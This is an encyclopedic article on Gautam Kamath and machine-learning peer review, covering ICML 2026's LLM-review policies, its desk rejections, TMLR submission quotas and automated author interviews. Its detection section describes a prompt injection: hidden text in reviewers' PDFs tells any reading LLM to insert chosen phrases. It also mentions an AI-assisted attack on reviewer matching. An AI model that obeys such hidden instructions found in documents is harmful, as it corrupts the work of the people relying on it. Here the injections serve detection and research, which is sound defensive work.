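# Gautam Kamath on Peer Review and Publishing in Machine Learning

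## Kamath's roles and how machine learning conferences review papers

Gautam Kamath is a computer scientist at New York University who works on privacy and robustness in statistics and machine learning. He is one of the editors-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) and was a communications chair of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Both introduced new reviewing rules for 2026, as submissions rose and researchers began using large language models (LLMs), AI systems that can write papers and review them. Kamath has explained many of these changes publicly, in statements signed with other organizers and in short posts of his own.

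Kamath took his PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Costis Daskalakis. He joined the school of computer science at the University of Waterloo, in Canada, in July 2019, according to the university's *Gautam Kamath* page. He moved to NYU's Courant Institute in 2026, which NYU Courant's *Welcome Courant's Newest Faculty Members (AY 2026-27)* (2026) announced on August 31. That year he also shared the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science's Presburger Award for young scientists. According to NYU Courant's *Incoming Professor Gautam Kamath Receives 2026 EATCS Presburger Award* (2026), the association honored his work on estimating quantities from high-dimensional data when an adversary has corrupted some of it. He has also connected that problem to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a published result barely changes if one person's record is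 added or removed; both require answers that a few records cannot change much.

Kamath's standing on peer review comes from the positions he has held rather than from that research, which is on other subjects. He co-chaired the program committee of a smaller theory conference, Algorithmic Learning Theory 2025, according to IEEE.tv's *Gautam Kamath* biography. He is one of TMLR's five editors-in-chief, with Laurent Charlin, Yoshitomo Matsubara, Naila Murray and Nihar Shah. Shah runs experiments on peer review and was ICML 2026's scientific integrity chair. Kamath is also communication chair for ICML 2027 and signed its new rules with the program chairs, according to the byline of *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues.

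An editor-in-chief is responsible for a journal's policy. At a conference, the program chairs set the reviewing rules and make the final decisions, and a communications chair helps explain them. So TMLR's rules are partly Kamath's own, but the ICML rules he announced may not be the ones he would have chosen.

### From submission to decision

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The three largest general ones are ICML, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each has one submission deadline a year and a fixed meeting date, so thousands of reviewers have to work in the same few weeks. TMLR, by contrast, takes submissions through most of the year.

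At ICML, authors first register an abstract and then upload the full paper to OpenReview, a non-profit website that most machine learning venues use for reviewing. Reviewing is double-blind, so the paper carries no names and the authors do not learn who reviewed it. But ICML lets authors post a preprint during review. It asks reviewers not to look for the preprint, though its organizers concede that they cannot enforce this. Papers that break the anonymity or format rules risk desk rejection, which means the organizers reject them without reviewers judging their merits.

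Conferences then match papers to reviewers. Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read, and software scores how similar each submission is to a reviewer's own publications. Bidding invites fraud, because members of a collusion ring can bid on one another's papers and then praise them. For that reason, the NeurIPS 2025 chairs relied less on bids and more on OpenReview's matching system, though they thought it probably added another kind of noise. Text matching can also be manipulated. *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025) documents a NeurIPS session at which Shah described an AI-assisted attack that had a 58% chance of moving a reviewer from 1,001st place to the top three for a chosen paper. OpenReview has since deployed countermeasures that Shah's team proposed.

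NeurIPS 2025 gave reviewers from May 29 to July 2 to write their reviews. NeurIPS (2025) scheduled authors' responses to the reviews (the "rebuttal") for July 24 to 30, followed by a week of discussion between reviewers and authors and another between reviewers and area chairs. Authors received decisions on September 18. For the next year, NeurIPS (2026) set a review period that was a week shorter, May 29 to June 25, for both its main track and its datasets track, with a week in July for emergency reviews.

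An area chair is a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers and recommends decisions. ICML wants people at the level of an assistant professor or above. Under NeurIPS's *AC Guidelines* (2025), the area chair makes the initial decision to accept or reject, with guidance from a senior area chair. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) explains that the program chairs often accepted papers the reviewers disliked because the area chairs argued for them. They also rejected highly rated papers when an area chair found a serious flaw after the rebuttal. Some of those papers' authors complained that they never got to answer the new objection. The chairs replied that giving everyone a fair chance to respond would add weeks to the schedule, and the conference date is fixed.

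ICLR 2026 showed how much can depend on area chairs. Partway through the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed immediately. According to a retrospective by ICLR (2026), the program chairs restored every score to its value before the rebuttals, froze the discussion, and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. Final decisions matched reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years, which the program chairs took as a sign that the repair had worked. This is weak evidence, since the overall pattern could look normal even if many individual papers were decided wrongly.

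### Submissions and reviewers

The counts below come from the NeurIPS chairs and the fact sheets of ICLR (2026) and ICML (2026). The ICLR 2027 figure in the last row has a weaker source. Organizers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a theory conference, rounded it when they cited it in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*.

| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
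| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 32% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | 27% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | – | 27% |
| ICLR 2027 | about 60,000 | – | – |

Between 2025 and 2026, ICLR's submissions grew by 68% and its list of reviewers by 18%. The number of area chairs nearly doubled, from 823 to 1,634. According to the retrospective, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, about one-sixth fewer people than the fact sheet lists as reviewers. Perhaps the rest signed up but never filed a review.

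ICLR's 27% acceptance rate is a share of all submissions, including 5,042 papers that authors withdrew before a decision. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision.

If each paper needed three reviews and each reviewer took five papers, 60,000 submissions would require 180,000 reviews and 36,000 reviewers, two-thirds more reviewers than ICLR had on its list in 2026. These round numbers are assumed for illustration, and they are optimistic. At ICLR's actual ratio of working reviewers to papers that year, 60,000 submissions would need about 55,000 reviewers. Early withdrawals and desk rejections would lower either figure.

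AI is only part of the cause of the growth in submissions. In its post on submission policies for 2027, ICLR dates much of the growth to before AI tools could play a real part in research. According to the post, the deeper problem is that a fast-growing field has many more newcomers than experts, and newcomers may not spot a common mistake in an experiment or know whether a result is new. LLMs then made it easy to produce what the organizers call "paper-shaped objects", whose authors may be unable to check the claims in them. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, also write that submissions have grown exponentially while the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly. Rejected papers add to the number of submissions too, because authors send them to the next conference, where new reviewers start again.

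It is hard to establish whether reviews have become worse. Khuong and colleagues drew a cycle in which more papers exhaust reviewers, tired reviewers write worse reviews, and weaker reviewing lets in weaker papers. The cycle is plausible, but their diagram is not evidence that it is happening. The NeurIPS 2025 chairs acknowledged more first-time area chairs and more noise, yet judged their decisions consistent with earlier standards. Reviewing was also noisy well before the surge in submissions. When two independent NeurIPS committees scored the same papers in 2014, their average scores showed little correlation. Asking people to grade reviews may not measure quality reliably either, because they can mistake length for care. In a randomized trial, Shah's team padded reviews with empty sentences, and researchers rated the padded versions 4.29 on average on a seven-point scale, against 3.73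 for the originals.

### Why authors have to review

Authors are an obvious source of more reviewers. Synced (2020), a technology news site, reported that NeurIPS 2020 was the first edition to require all authors to agree to review if asked. Its organizers said this would enlarge the reviewer pool and spread the work more fairly. The practice is now usually called reciprocal reviewing, and each paper's authors usually name one of themselves as a reviewer. NeurIPS (2025) presented this as a partnership in which authors expect prompt, careful feedback and so owe the same to others.

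ICML 2026 required authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and anyone with four or more papers had to serve in some role, though the conference allowed exemptions, according to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues. A qualified reviewer needed the research experience of a second-year graduate student and primary authorship of at least two peer-reviewed papers. The conference planned to assign each reviewer five or six papers, with no reductions. The best quarter of reviewers got free registration.

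In principle, the scheme produces more reviews than it uses, since a submission needs three or four reviews and brings in a person who writes five. In practice the surplus is smaller, partly because one person can be the named reviewer on several papers and still review only one person's load. Some papers also supply no reviewer. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author among the reviewers or chairs. The organizers desk-rejected a quarter of those and accepted the ones that went to full review at about half the rate of other papers. They noted that some of these papers were excellent, so a conference that excluded the whole group would lose good work. Partly because of this problem, ICLR and other conferences have since limited the number of submissions per author.

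Requiring people to review also does nothing to make them keen. The NeurIPS 2025 chairs noticed reviewers who raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. Conferences have responded with penalties, which can include rejecting a reciprocal reviewer's own paper. NeurIPS 2025 let its chairs withhold reviews from authors who were late with their own, and rejected 11 of more than 21,000 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer, though there were very likely other cases. In March 2026, ICML rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had used LLMs after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) announced the rejections, and Kamath was among the signatories.

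### Where Kamath writes

That announcement appeared on ICML's blog, which was new for the 2026 conference. In *What the ICML 2026 Communications Chairs Were Up To*, Kamath, Gorman and Emerson (2026) described the blog as the definitive source for significant updates and said that other chairs wrote or helped write most of the posts. The three communications chairs had agreed at the outset to be open, hoping that people who disliked a decision would at least see the thinking behind it. They also handled the press and ran the conference's accounts on X (87,433 followers), LinkedIn (25,842) and Bluesky (1,259). Nobody knows who has the password to ICML's Facebook page, which has about 18,000 followers.

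A signed committee statement is good evidence of what ICML did and why its organizers said they did it. It is weaker evidence of Kamath's own views, because it shows that he signed the text but not who argued for what beforehand. Posts from the conference's own accounts are weaker still, since the communications chairs wrote many of them closely with the program chairs. The TMLR blog is somewhere in between, because he shares responsibility for TMLR's policy.

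Kamath also posts under his own name on X and Bluesky. Outside X, many of his X posts can be read only through aggregators, sites that copy or summarize posts, and a copy may omit the rest of the thread. A single short post is weak evidence of a settled opinion, and a link shared without comment doesn't show whether he approves of its content.

Kamath's publicly available posts on reviewing start in late 2025, around the time ICML 2026 opened for submissions. They don't go back far enough to establish whether he held the same views before LLMs became a problem for reviewers.

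## ICML 2026: papers rejected because reviewers used language models

ICML barred reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. As the program chairs planned the 2026 conference, some senior researchers told them that a complete ban was unrealistic. Others warned that authors would stop trusting the process if reviewers let LLMs make their judgments for them. The chairs decided to run two policies side by side, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explained in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025).

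### Policy A and Policy B

Policy A banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spell checkers. Policy B allowed reviewers to give a submission to an LLM for help understanding it and finding related work, and to use an LLM to polish reviews they had written. The LLM service was not allowed to train on the paper and had to limit how long it kept the data. Reviewers still could not ask an LLM to summarize the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or suggest questions for the authors. ICML recommended that they ask the LLM for clarification while reading, form their opinion and write their notes without it, and then use it only to polish the review.

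The chairs had two small surveys of past reviewers to guide them. The first went to 1,100 people, of whom 150 replied, and several asked why a total ban was not among the options. The chairs then put that option to another 500 people, and 74 replied. About 40% strongly preferred Policy A as reviewers, and about 30% strongly preferred Policy B. About half would have required Policy A for their own papers. Support for a ban was lower when researchers had to make the actual choice. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors required Policy A for 29% of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred Policy A, a third preferred Policy B, and half accepted either.

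Authors who wanted their papers reviewed without LLMs had to be willing to follow Policy A if they also reviewed. ICML assigned each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed. Papers that required Policy A went only to Policy A reviewers, and the rest could go to reviewers under either policy. Policy A applied to 63% of reviewers, most of whom had accepted either policy. Agarwal and colleagues stressed afterwards that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had been assigned Policy A. The 486 reviewers whom area chairs recruited partway through all had to follow Policy A. OpenReview showed reviewers their assigned policy and repeated it on every paper they had to review.

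### How ICML detected LLM use

To find violations, the organizers hid text in the PDFs they sent to reviewers, using a method based on work by Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah. They built a dictionary of about 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. The hidden text, which a human reader would not normally see, instructed any LLM that read the PDF to include both phrases in its review. The organizers then searched each review for its paper's two phrases. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

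The chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases is less than one in ten billion. The chance of wrongly flagging a review is higher, because a review may contain several of the dictionary's phrases by accident. If it contains ten, the chance that they include both of the paper's phrases is about (10/170,000)², or one in 290 million. Over the roughly 53,000 reviews written under Policy A, the chance of even one false match is then about 0.0002. The ten is an assumption, but the result is close to the organizers' March 26 figure of 0.0001 for the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review.

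That figure covers coincidences, not the violations the method missed, and the organizers acknowledged that it may have caught only some of the most careless violations. The same search matched 1.5% of reviews under Policy A and 2.9% under Policy B, although more than nine in ten Policy B reviewers who answered a later survey had used an LLM. ICML took no action over the Policy B matches because that policy allowed reviewers to give the paper to an LLM.

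The organizers did not use ordinary AI-text detectors, which judge from the writing itself whether an LLM produced it. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five such detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often labeled a review as LLM-written when a person had written it and an LLM had polished it. At a conference of ICML's size, even a low error rate would have led to hundreds of false accusations.

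### The reviewer's own paper as the penalty

On March 18, 2026, Kamath and six other organizers announced the results. They had found and deleted 795 reviews, by 506 reviewers, that broke Policy A. Fifty-one of those reviewers had broken the policy in more than half of their reviews, so ICML deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers that had named them, about 2% of submissions.

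The first version of the announcement described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, and the organizers corrected this on March 26. 108 of them were not the reciprocal reviewer for any paper still under consideration, so they lost their reviews but no paper for the same violation. At ICML's overall acceptance rate of 27%, roughly 130 of the 497 rejected papers would otherwise have been accepted.

The penalty also created work for people who had done nothing wrong. Area chairs had to look for new reviews to replace the deleted ones, and the organizers warned that some of the punished authors might stop responding as reviewers.

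Reciprocal reviewing let conferences penalize reviewers through their own submissions. In 2025, NeurIPS withheld the reviews of late reviewers' papers from them and their co-authors. In the worst case, they all lost the first five days of the period for answering reviews. NeurIPS borrowed the idea from KDD, a data-mining conference. It also adopted a harsher sanction from CVPR, a computer vision conference, which was to reject the papers of grossly negligent reviewers. The organizers would first notify the reviewer and ask for a better review.

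ICML's March statement describes no such second chance. Its rules for 2026 were also broader. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a reviewer or area chair who neglects their duties can have every paper they co-authored rejected, whatever its merit. Missed deadlines, poor reviews, failure to communicate and breaches of the LLM policy all count as neglect. If other conferences or journals ask, ICML can also give them the names of people who broke its ethics rules. The organizers say that in March they rejected only the papers for which the offender was the designated reviewer, not everything that person had co-authored.

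### Objections to the rejections

Most machine learning papers have several authors. Usually only one of them had broken the rule, but the others had their paper rejected too. A doctoral student whose co-author did the reviewing could face months of delay.

The organizers answered that the reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use LLMs. When submissions opened, Agarwal and colleagues had already warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all of their papers rejected, and that other abuses could lead to the rejection of a group leader's papers even if the leader didn't know about the abuse.

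This answers any complaint that the penalty was a surprise, but it is a weaker answer to the co-authors, who had made no promise about someone else's reviews and could not easily have prevented the violation. Reviewers must keep the papers they review confidential, and ICML showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer. A co-author could ask a colleague to follow the rules but had no way to check. The better argument for the penalty is that careless reviewers risk little damage to their reputations, since they are anonymous to authors, and a pending paper is one of the few things a conference can withhold at once. Some respondents to ICML's later survey suggested banning offenders from submitting for several years. That would spare this year's co-authors but do less to deter a reviewer with no plans to submit again.

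Others object to the hidden instructions, which NeurIPS 2026 also used. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* collected reactions to their use there. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship reviewing depends on. He had also moved to reject a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions, but reversed himself after finding them in a second paper. His mistake was reasonable, because ICML, for one, forbids authors to hide instructions to LLMs in their papers.

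The ICML organizers had presented the rejections as a way to protect trust among researchers. Shah told The Transmitter that the effort had received "overwhelming support", and that people were tired of colleagues pasting in AI-generated reviews. Shah led the effort, so he may have overestimated its popularity. Several respondents to the later survey did praise the method, but they thought it was already obsolete.

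Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a more sweeping criticism. In Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026), he called it "farce" to reject papers under a policy built on a survey with 74 replies. He thinks that acceptance is close to random anyway, and that each new rule makes reviewing more onerous and mechanical, which gives people another reason to leave it to an LLM. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, similarly said of NeurIPS that reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the visible point of failure.

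Others would punish bad reviewing whether or not the reviewer used an LLM. In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, xz-liu describes using an LLM under Policy B to check whether papers' comparisons were fair, and winning an award as one of ICML's top reviewers. xz-liu also received a review with more than twenty objections, several of them false, and suspected that an LLM had written it. xz-liu concludes that LLMs make careful reviewers somewhat better and careless or hostile ones much worse, so conferences should remove people who repeatedly write destructive reviews, however they write them. This would address the harm more directly, but area chairs would have to judge the quality of thousands of reviews, which is far harder to do consistently than searching for two phrases.

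### Did the choice of policy matter?

ICML built an experiment into the two policies. Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed Policy B and randomly switched a tenth of them to Policy A reviewers only. The other papers could have reviewers under both policies. The group running the experiment included all four program chairs and Shah, but not Kamath.

| Outcome | Switched to Policy A (1,686 papers) | Left under Policy B (15,191 papers) |
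|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Scores and decisions hardly differed. Reviews were about 7% longer under Policy B, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, but half of the difference in ratings disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. This fits the result of Shah's trial with padded reviews.

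The researchers also randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who had said they would accept either. They then compared the two groups' reviews of the same papers, 940 in all. The average scores differed by 0.002 points. Policy B reviews were about 5.5% longer, and this time area chairs saw no difference in quality.

The experiment tested the rules rather than LLMs themselves, because many reviewers under Policy A used LLMs anyway. How much it shows about LLMs depends on how much the two groups differed in using them. Pangram, an AI-text detector that the researchers used for analysis and not for punishment, classed 48% of sampled reviews from the Policy A group as human-written, against 35% from the Policy B group. If this gap of 13 percentage points is the true difference in LLM use, using an LLM could shift a reviewer's score by about half a point, up or down, without the experiment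 detecting it. If the true difference is about 69 percentage points, as reviewers' survey answers imply, the largest shift the experiment could have missed is about a tenth of a point. So there is good evidence that the choice between ICML's two policies made little difference to which papers got in, but weaker evidence that LLMs do not affect reviewers' judgments.

The organizers wrote that in the March rejections they were only enforcing an agreement, not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. They did not defend the rejections as a way to make decisions more accurate. The finding also makes that defense harder, though the experiment did not isolate the careless copying that ICML caught.

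### What reviewers admitted

After the decisions, the same team surveyed reviewers and area chairs anonymously and received 1,486 responses. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had worked under Policy A, 165 (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. Under Policy B, 36.5% reported at least one use the policy explicitly prohibited, such as having an LLM draft part of the review.

The survey's 22.5% is a share of reviewers, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.5% of Policy A reviews that ICML flagged. The 506 people ICML caught were roughly 5% of the reviewers under Policy A. The survey also counted any use of an LLM, including fixing the wording of a sentence, whereas the hidden phrases could reveal a violation only if an LLM had read the PDF and its text ended up in the review. The researchers excluded the people ICML had already caught, which lowers the survey figure. Respondents chose to take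 part, and winners of ICML's top reviewing award made up 41% of the reviewers who answered, compared with 25% of all reviewers, although adjusting for this moved the 22.5% only to 23.3%. The survey shows that violations were much more common than the March count indicated, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how common.

Respondents who admitted doubtful uses often blamed their workload, which fits Recht's argument that burdensome reviewing drives people to LLMs. Many were also unsure what was allowed. Marie Soulière, who heads editorial ethics at the publisher Frontiers, had said in March that the ICML case showed a need for clear guidance, according to an excerpt from *Nature* in Library Learning Space (2026). That is a fairer criticism of Policy B than of Policy A, which was very clear. Policy B neither allowed nor prohibited some common uses, such as having an LLM check whether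 a paper was technically correct, which about 41% of its reviewers did.

Kim and colleagues, who include most of the people who signed the March rejections, concluded that conferences without robust enforcement may do better with guidance, shared norms and rewards than with strict rules. Survey respondents disagreed about how to deal with the difficulty of enforcement. Some wanted a total ban because they thought any permitted use would spread, while others wanted few restrictions because they thought only honest reviewers would obey them.

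### Kamath's part

Kamath does not appear to have answered Recht or the other critics in his own name. He wrote his explanation of ICML's approach with the other communications chairs in August 2026. They argued that machine learning research is changing quickly enough to need significant measures, and that everyone should understand what the organizers decide and why. The chairs also followed online discussion of the conference and used ICML's social media accounts to answer reactions to the hidden instructions.

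The March announcement largely met that standard. It gave the detection method, its limits and the counts, and the organizers openly marked their correction. Openness can make detection harder, so the NeurIPS 2026 organizers declined to discuss their own hidden instructions in detail. ICML's hidden instructions were public knowledge for almost the whole review period, yet hundreds of reviewers still triggered them.

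Kamath could sign the announcement and still accept some use of LLMs in reviewing. The announcement opened by calling AI a valuable part of researchers' work, and TMLR, which he helps run, uses LLMs to look for flaws in submissions.

Kamath wrote two short posts under his own name about the quality of reviews more generally. On November 17, 2025, while authors at ICLR 2026 were answering their reviews, he posted about reviewers who raise objections and then disappear. The area chair then has to guess whether the authors' answer was good enough. ICML's 2026 rules treated failure to communicate as neglect, so a reviewer who did this at ICML could have had their own paper rejected even if they never used an LLM.

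On December 28 he posted about an ICLR reviewer who had objected to the term "Byzantine". In distributed computing, a Byzantine participant may behave in any way, including by sending false data to sabotage the result. The term dates from the 1980s and is standard in research on machine learning with untrustworthy participants, a subject close to Kamath's own work on corrupted data. The objection would suggest that the reviewer was new to the subject, and ICLR's organizers had described a shortage of experts in a fast-growing field. Both posts came months before the ICML rejections, so they do not show what Kamath thinks about rejecting a paper because its reviewer used an LLM.

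## TMLR: author quotas and the duty to defend a paper

On June 22, 2026, Kamath posted on X that TMLR had taken about 60 days to receive 500 submissions in late 2025, but only 19 days most recently. That is an increase from about 8 submissions a day to about 26, which he called "unsustainable" for a journal run by volunteers. TMLR took no new papers from December 2 to January 5, so if the 60 days included part of that break, the real increase was somewhat smaller.

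TMLR has always limited how much work it gives each volunteer. It opened in 2022 with more than 150 action editors, its equivalent of area chairs, and more than 1,500 reviewers. TMLR said then that they could handle 150 submissions a month, and that it would pause submissions rather than raise workloads or let reviews run late. Submissions reached that level in 2024, but by then the journal had 418 action editors and 2,026 reviewers, according to the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024). In June 2026, submissions were arriving at a rate of about 800 a month.

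Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, every paper that goes to review gets at least three reviewers. By default, TMLR assigns at most six papers a year to each reviewer and twelve to each action editor. A full year at June's rate would bring about 9,600 submissions. If all of them went to review, the journal would need about 4,800 reviewers and 800 action editors, roughly twice as many as it had in 2024. Desk rejections would reduce the number of reviewers needed.

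### How the quota works

On June 17, five days before Kamath's post, TMLR's editors-in-chief had jointly announced a yearly limit on submissions per author, in *Annual Author Submission Quotas for TMLR*. It took effect on July 1. The formula comes from work that one of them published alone, Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*

Most submission limits count each paper in full against every author. Shah objects that a professor who supervises many projects soon reaches the limit, and then students who have submitted very little cannot submit their work with that professor. Dividing each paper's count equally among its authors would instead let anyone submit ten times as many papers by putting ten names on each.

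Shah's rule falls between the two. Each author starts the year with a budget equal to the number of papers a sole author may submit. With the values TMLR chose, a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

f(a) = 1 / (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/aᵖ)

The exponent *p* controls how quickly the amount a paper counts against each author's quota falls as the paper gains authors. At *p* = 0 the authors split the paper equally. A journal can set *p* by deciding how many papers a sole author may submit, and how many someone may submit if all their papers have some larger number of authors. TMLR set these limits at two papers for a sole author and nine for someone whose papers all have nine authors, which makes *p* about 0.54.

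| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 |

A sole author uses 1 unit of quota per paper and runs out after two. For a paper with five authors, the sum in the formula is 1 + 0.69 + 0.55 + 0.47 + 0.42, or 3.13, so each author uses 1/3.13, about 0.32, and has 1.68 left. One of them could then submit one paper alone and two more with four coauthors, but not a second paper alone. Every author must have enough quota left, so a professor who has run out can still hold up a student's work, though it takes more papers to run out when they are coauthored.

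The rule resembles quadratic voting, in which the number of votes a person can cast grows with the square root of what they spend. For large teams, TMLR's allowance grows in about the same way, so quadrupling the number of authors on each paper roughly doubles the allowance.

The values TMLR chose leave some room for abuse. Shah proved that at *p* = 1, adding people who did nothing cannot raise a lead author's total credit above the maximum for a sole author. The proof uses a model in which the lead author of a nine-author paper gets about 35% of the credit for it. Below *p* = 1 the guarantee fails, as Shah acknowledges. Someone who writes alone can submit two papers and earn 2 units of credit, but someone who padded every paper to nine names could submit nine papers and earn about 3.2. At *p* = 1 the limit would be five such papers, but it would also apply to honest members of nine-person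 teams. The editors accepted a greater risk of padding to be more generous to real collaborations.

The eight added authors do each use up some of their own quota, and TMLR requires everyone listed to have made a substantial intellectual contribution. Trading authorship reduces the number of papers people can submit. Two people who work alone can submit four papers a year between them, but only three if they add each other to every one.

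A quota also affects only people who would otherwise exceed it. If TMLR's growth comes mainly from newcomers sending one or two papers each, the quota will do little to slow it. Shah suggests giving a larger quota to people who review or edit, and returning part of the quota a paper used if it is accepted. Neither change would show whether authors understand what they have submitted.

### Kamath's argument

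Kamath had taken up that problem six months earlier. On December 22, 2025, he posted that anyone who claims a result has an obligation to defend it, and that the obligation is stronger now that AI makes claims easy to make while checking them still takes a lot of work. He did not say in this short post what counts as an adequate defense. A month before asking this of authors, he had complained about reviewers who raise objections and disappear.

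It makes sense to put the burden on authors because they can usually defend a paper with the least effort. Someone who ran an experiment can explain a strange number in a few minutes, while a reviewer may need days to work out where it came from. LLMs have also removed much of the effort that used to discourage people from submitting work they had not checked.

TMLR's rules already contain a version of this duty. Authors may use LLMs, but everyone listed must take full responsibility for the entire paper. This responsibility covers their own work, whereas under ICML's penalty people lost their papers because of someone else's reviews. ICLR publishes authors' names after review even when it rejects a paper, and gives a similar reason. It says people who ask for reviewers' time should be willing to stand behind their work in public. TMLR lets authors stay anonymous if it rejects their paper,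 so they risk less by submitting something they cannot defend.

Some authors do not check what they submit. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, listed 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that contained unfinished material. Several had captions stating that the results were invented and should be replaced with real measurements before submission. He also found more than a dozen preprints with similar statements. The abstract of one reported a 100% success rate, taken from a table labeled "Planning scenario, not measured results". Shah verified the examples by hand and cautioned that they do not establish that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. Twenty papers are a tiny share of about 60,000, but the search could find only papers whose text disclosed the problem.

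The weaker part of Kamath's argument is the premise that checking a paper will remain a lot of work. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) used an LLM agent to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Eleven machine learning researchers examined 120 of the findings and judged only 1.7% to be wrong, though they thought others were trivial.

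So an LLM can now do some of the checking that reviewers rarely have time for. But most of the discrepancies were incomplete code or differences between the code and the paper's description of it, and someone still has to decide whether they undermine the result. The median was seven discrepancies per paper, so easier checking produces more questions, and the authors are best placed to answer them. Kamath's argument would be weakest for a claim that others can verify completely without the authors, such as a computer-checked mathematical proof, and is much stronger for an experiment that is expensive to repeat.

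TMLR has started to use AI for checking too. On July 4, 2026, the editors-in-chief announced an experiment in which every submission gets one AI-generated review of its soundness alongside the usual human reviews. TMLR accepts a paper if the evidence supports its claims and at least some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings. The AI review covers only the first criterion, leaving the second to people.

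Even advice of this kind can change how researchers work. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026) separates checks for basic violations, such as fake citations, from attempts to judge scientific quality by signals software can detect. She argues that authors will work toward whatever signals the software rewards, even if a human makes the final decision. She does not want to ban AI reviews, but she wants their designers to state what they assume about good research. Her warning applies to TMLR because judging soundness takes more than looking for fake citations. If the AI reviewer regularly asked for one kind of extra experiment, authors would soon include it whether or not it helped.

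On August 28 the editors jointly gave clear writing more weight in acceptance decisions. TMLR already required clear writing, so this was a change of emphasis. The change fits Kamath's argument, since a clear paper takes less work to check. Clear writing is less useful as a test of whether the author understands the work, because an LLM can produce readable prose even when the author does not.

### Shah's questions to authors

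Shah tried asking authors directly. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the trial. While he was the editor on duty from August 14 to 28, Shah informally picked ten papers headed for desk rejection and told their authors through OpenReview that an editor would like to talk before sending the paper to review. One author withdrew the paper, another was too busy, and eight agreed to meet, though one of the eight did not turn up.

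The remaining seven papers' authors included students, independent researchers and at least one university teacher. Most of the ten papers had a single author, so few people could say that a colleague had done the part in question. Shah asked basic questions about the problem a paper addressed, its notation and its claimed results, and technical questions about particular expressions, theoretical results and experimental choices. Most authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work, and on three papers they failed the basic ones. TMLR rejected all ten papers.

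Shah published the results under his own name on September 16, in a post titled *Asking Authors About Their Own Papers*. Kamath shared it on X, where, according to 机器之心, he called the experiment heroic and said it confirmed many people's suspicion that some authors do not know what is in their papers.

The trial supports that claim, because a few clear cases are enough to show that such authors exist. It can't show how common they are, because Shah chose only papers that already looked bad enough to reject and had no comparison group of authors with stronger submissions. Even if the seven had been a random sample, three failures would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 82%. Some people may also have done badly because they were nervous or were speaking a second language to an editor who could reject their paper. The trial also doesn't show that interviews lead to better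 decisions, since these papers were headed for rejection anyway.

### Automated interviews and a higher bar

An editor cannot hold a conversation about each of 26 submissions a day. TMLR's editors-in-chief announced in *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (December 1, 2026) that from January 2027 some authors will have to take an automated interview before full review. The system, greCAPTCHA, writes questions about a paper and the author's stated contribution to it, then grades the answers. Shah helped develop it.

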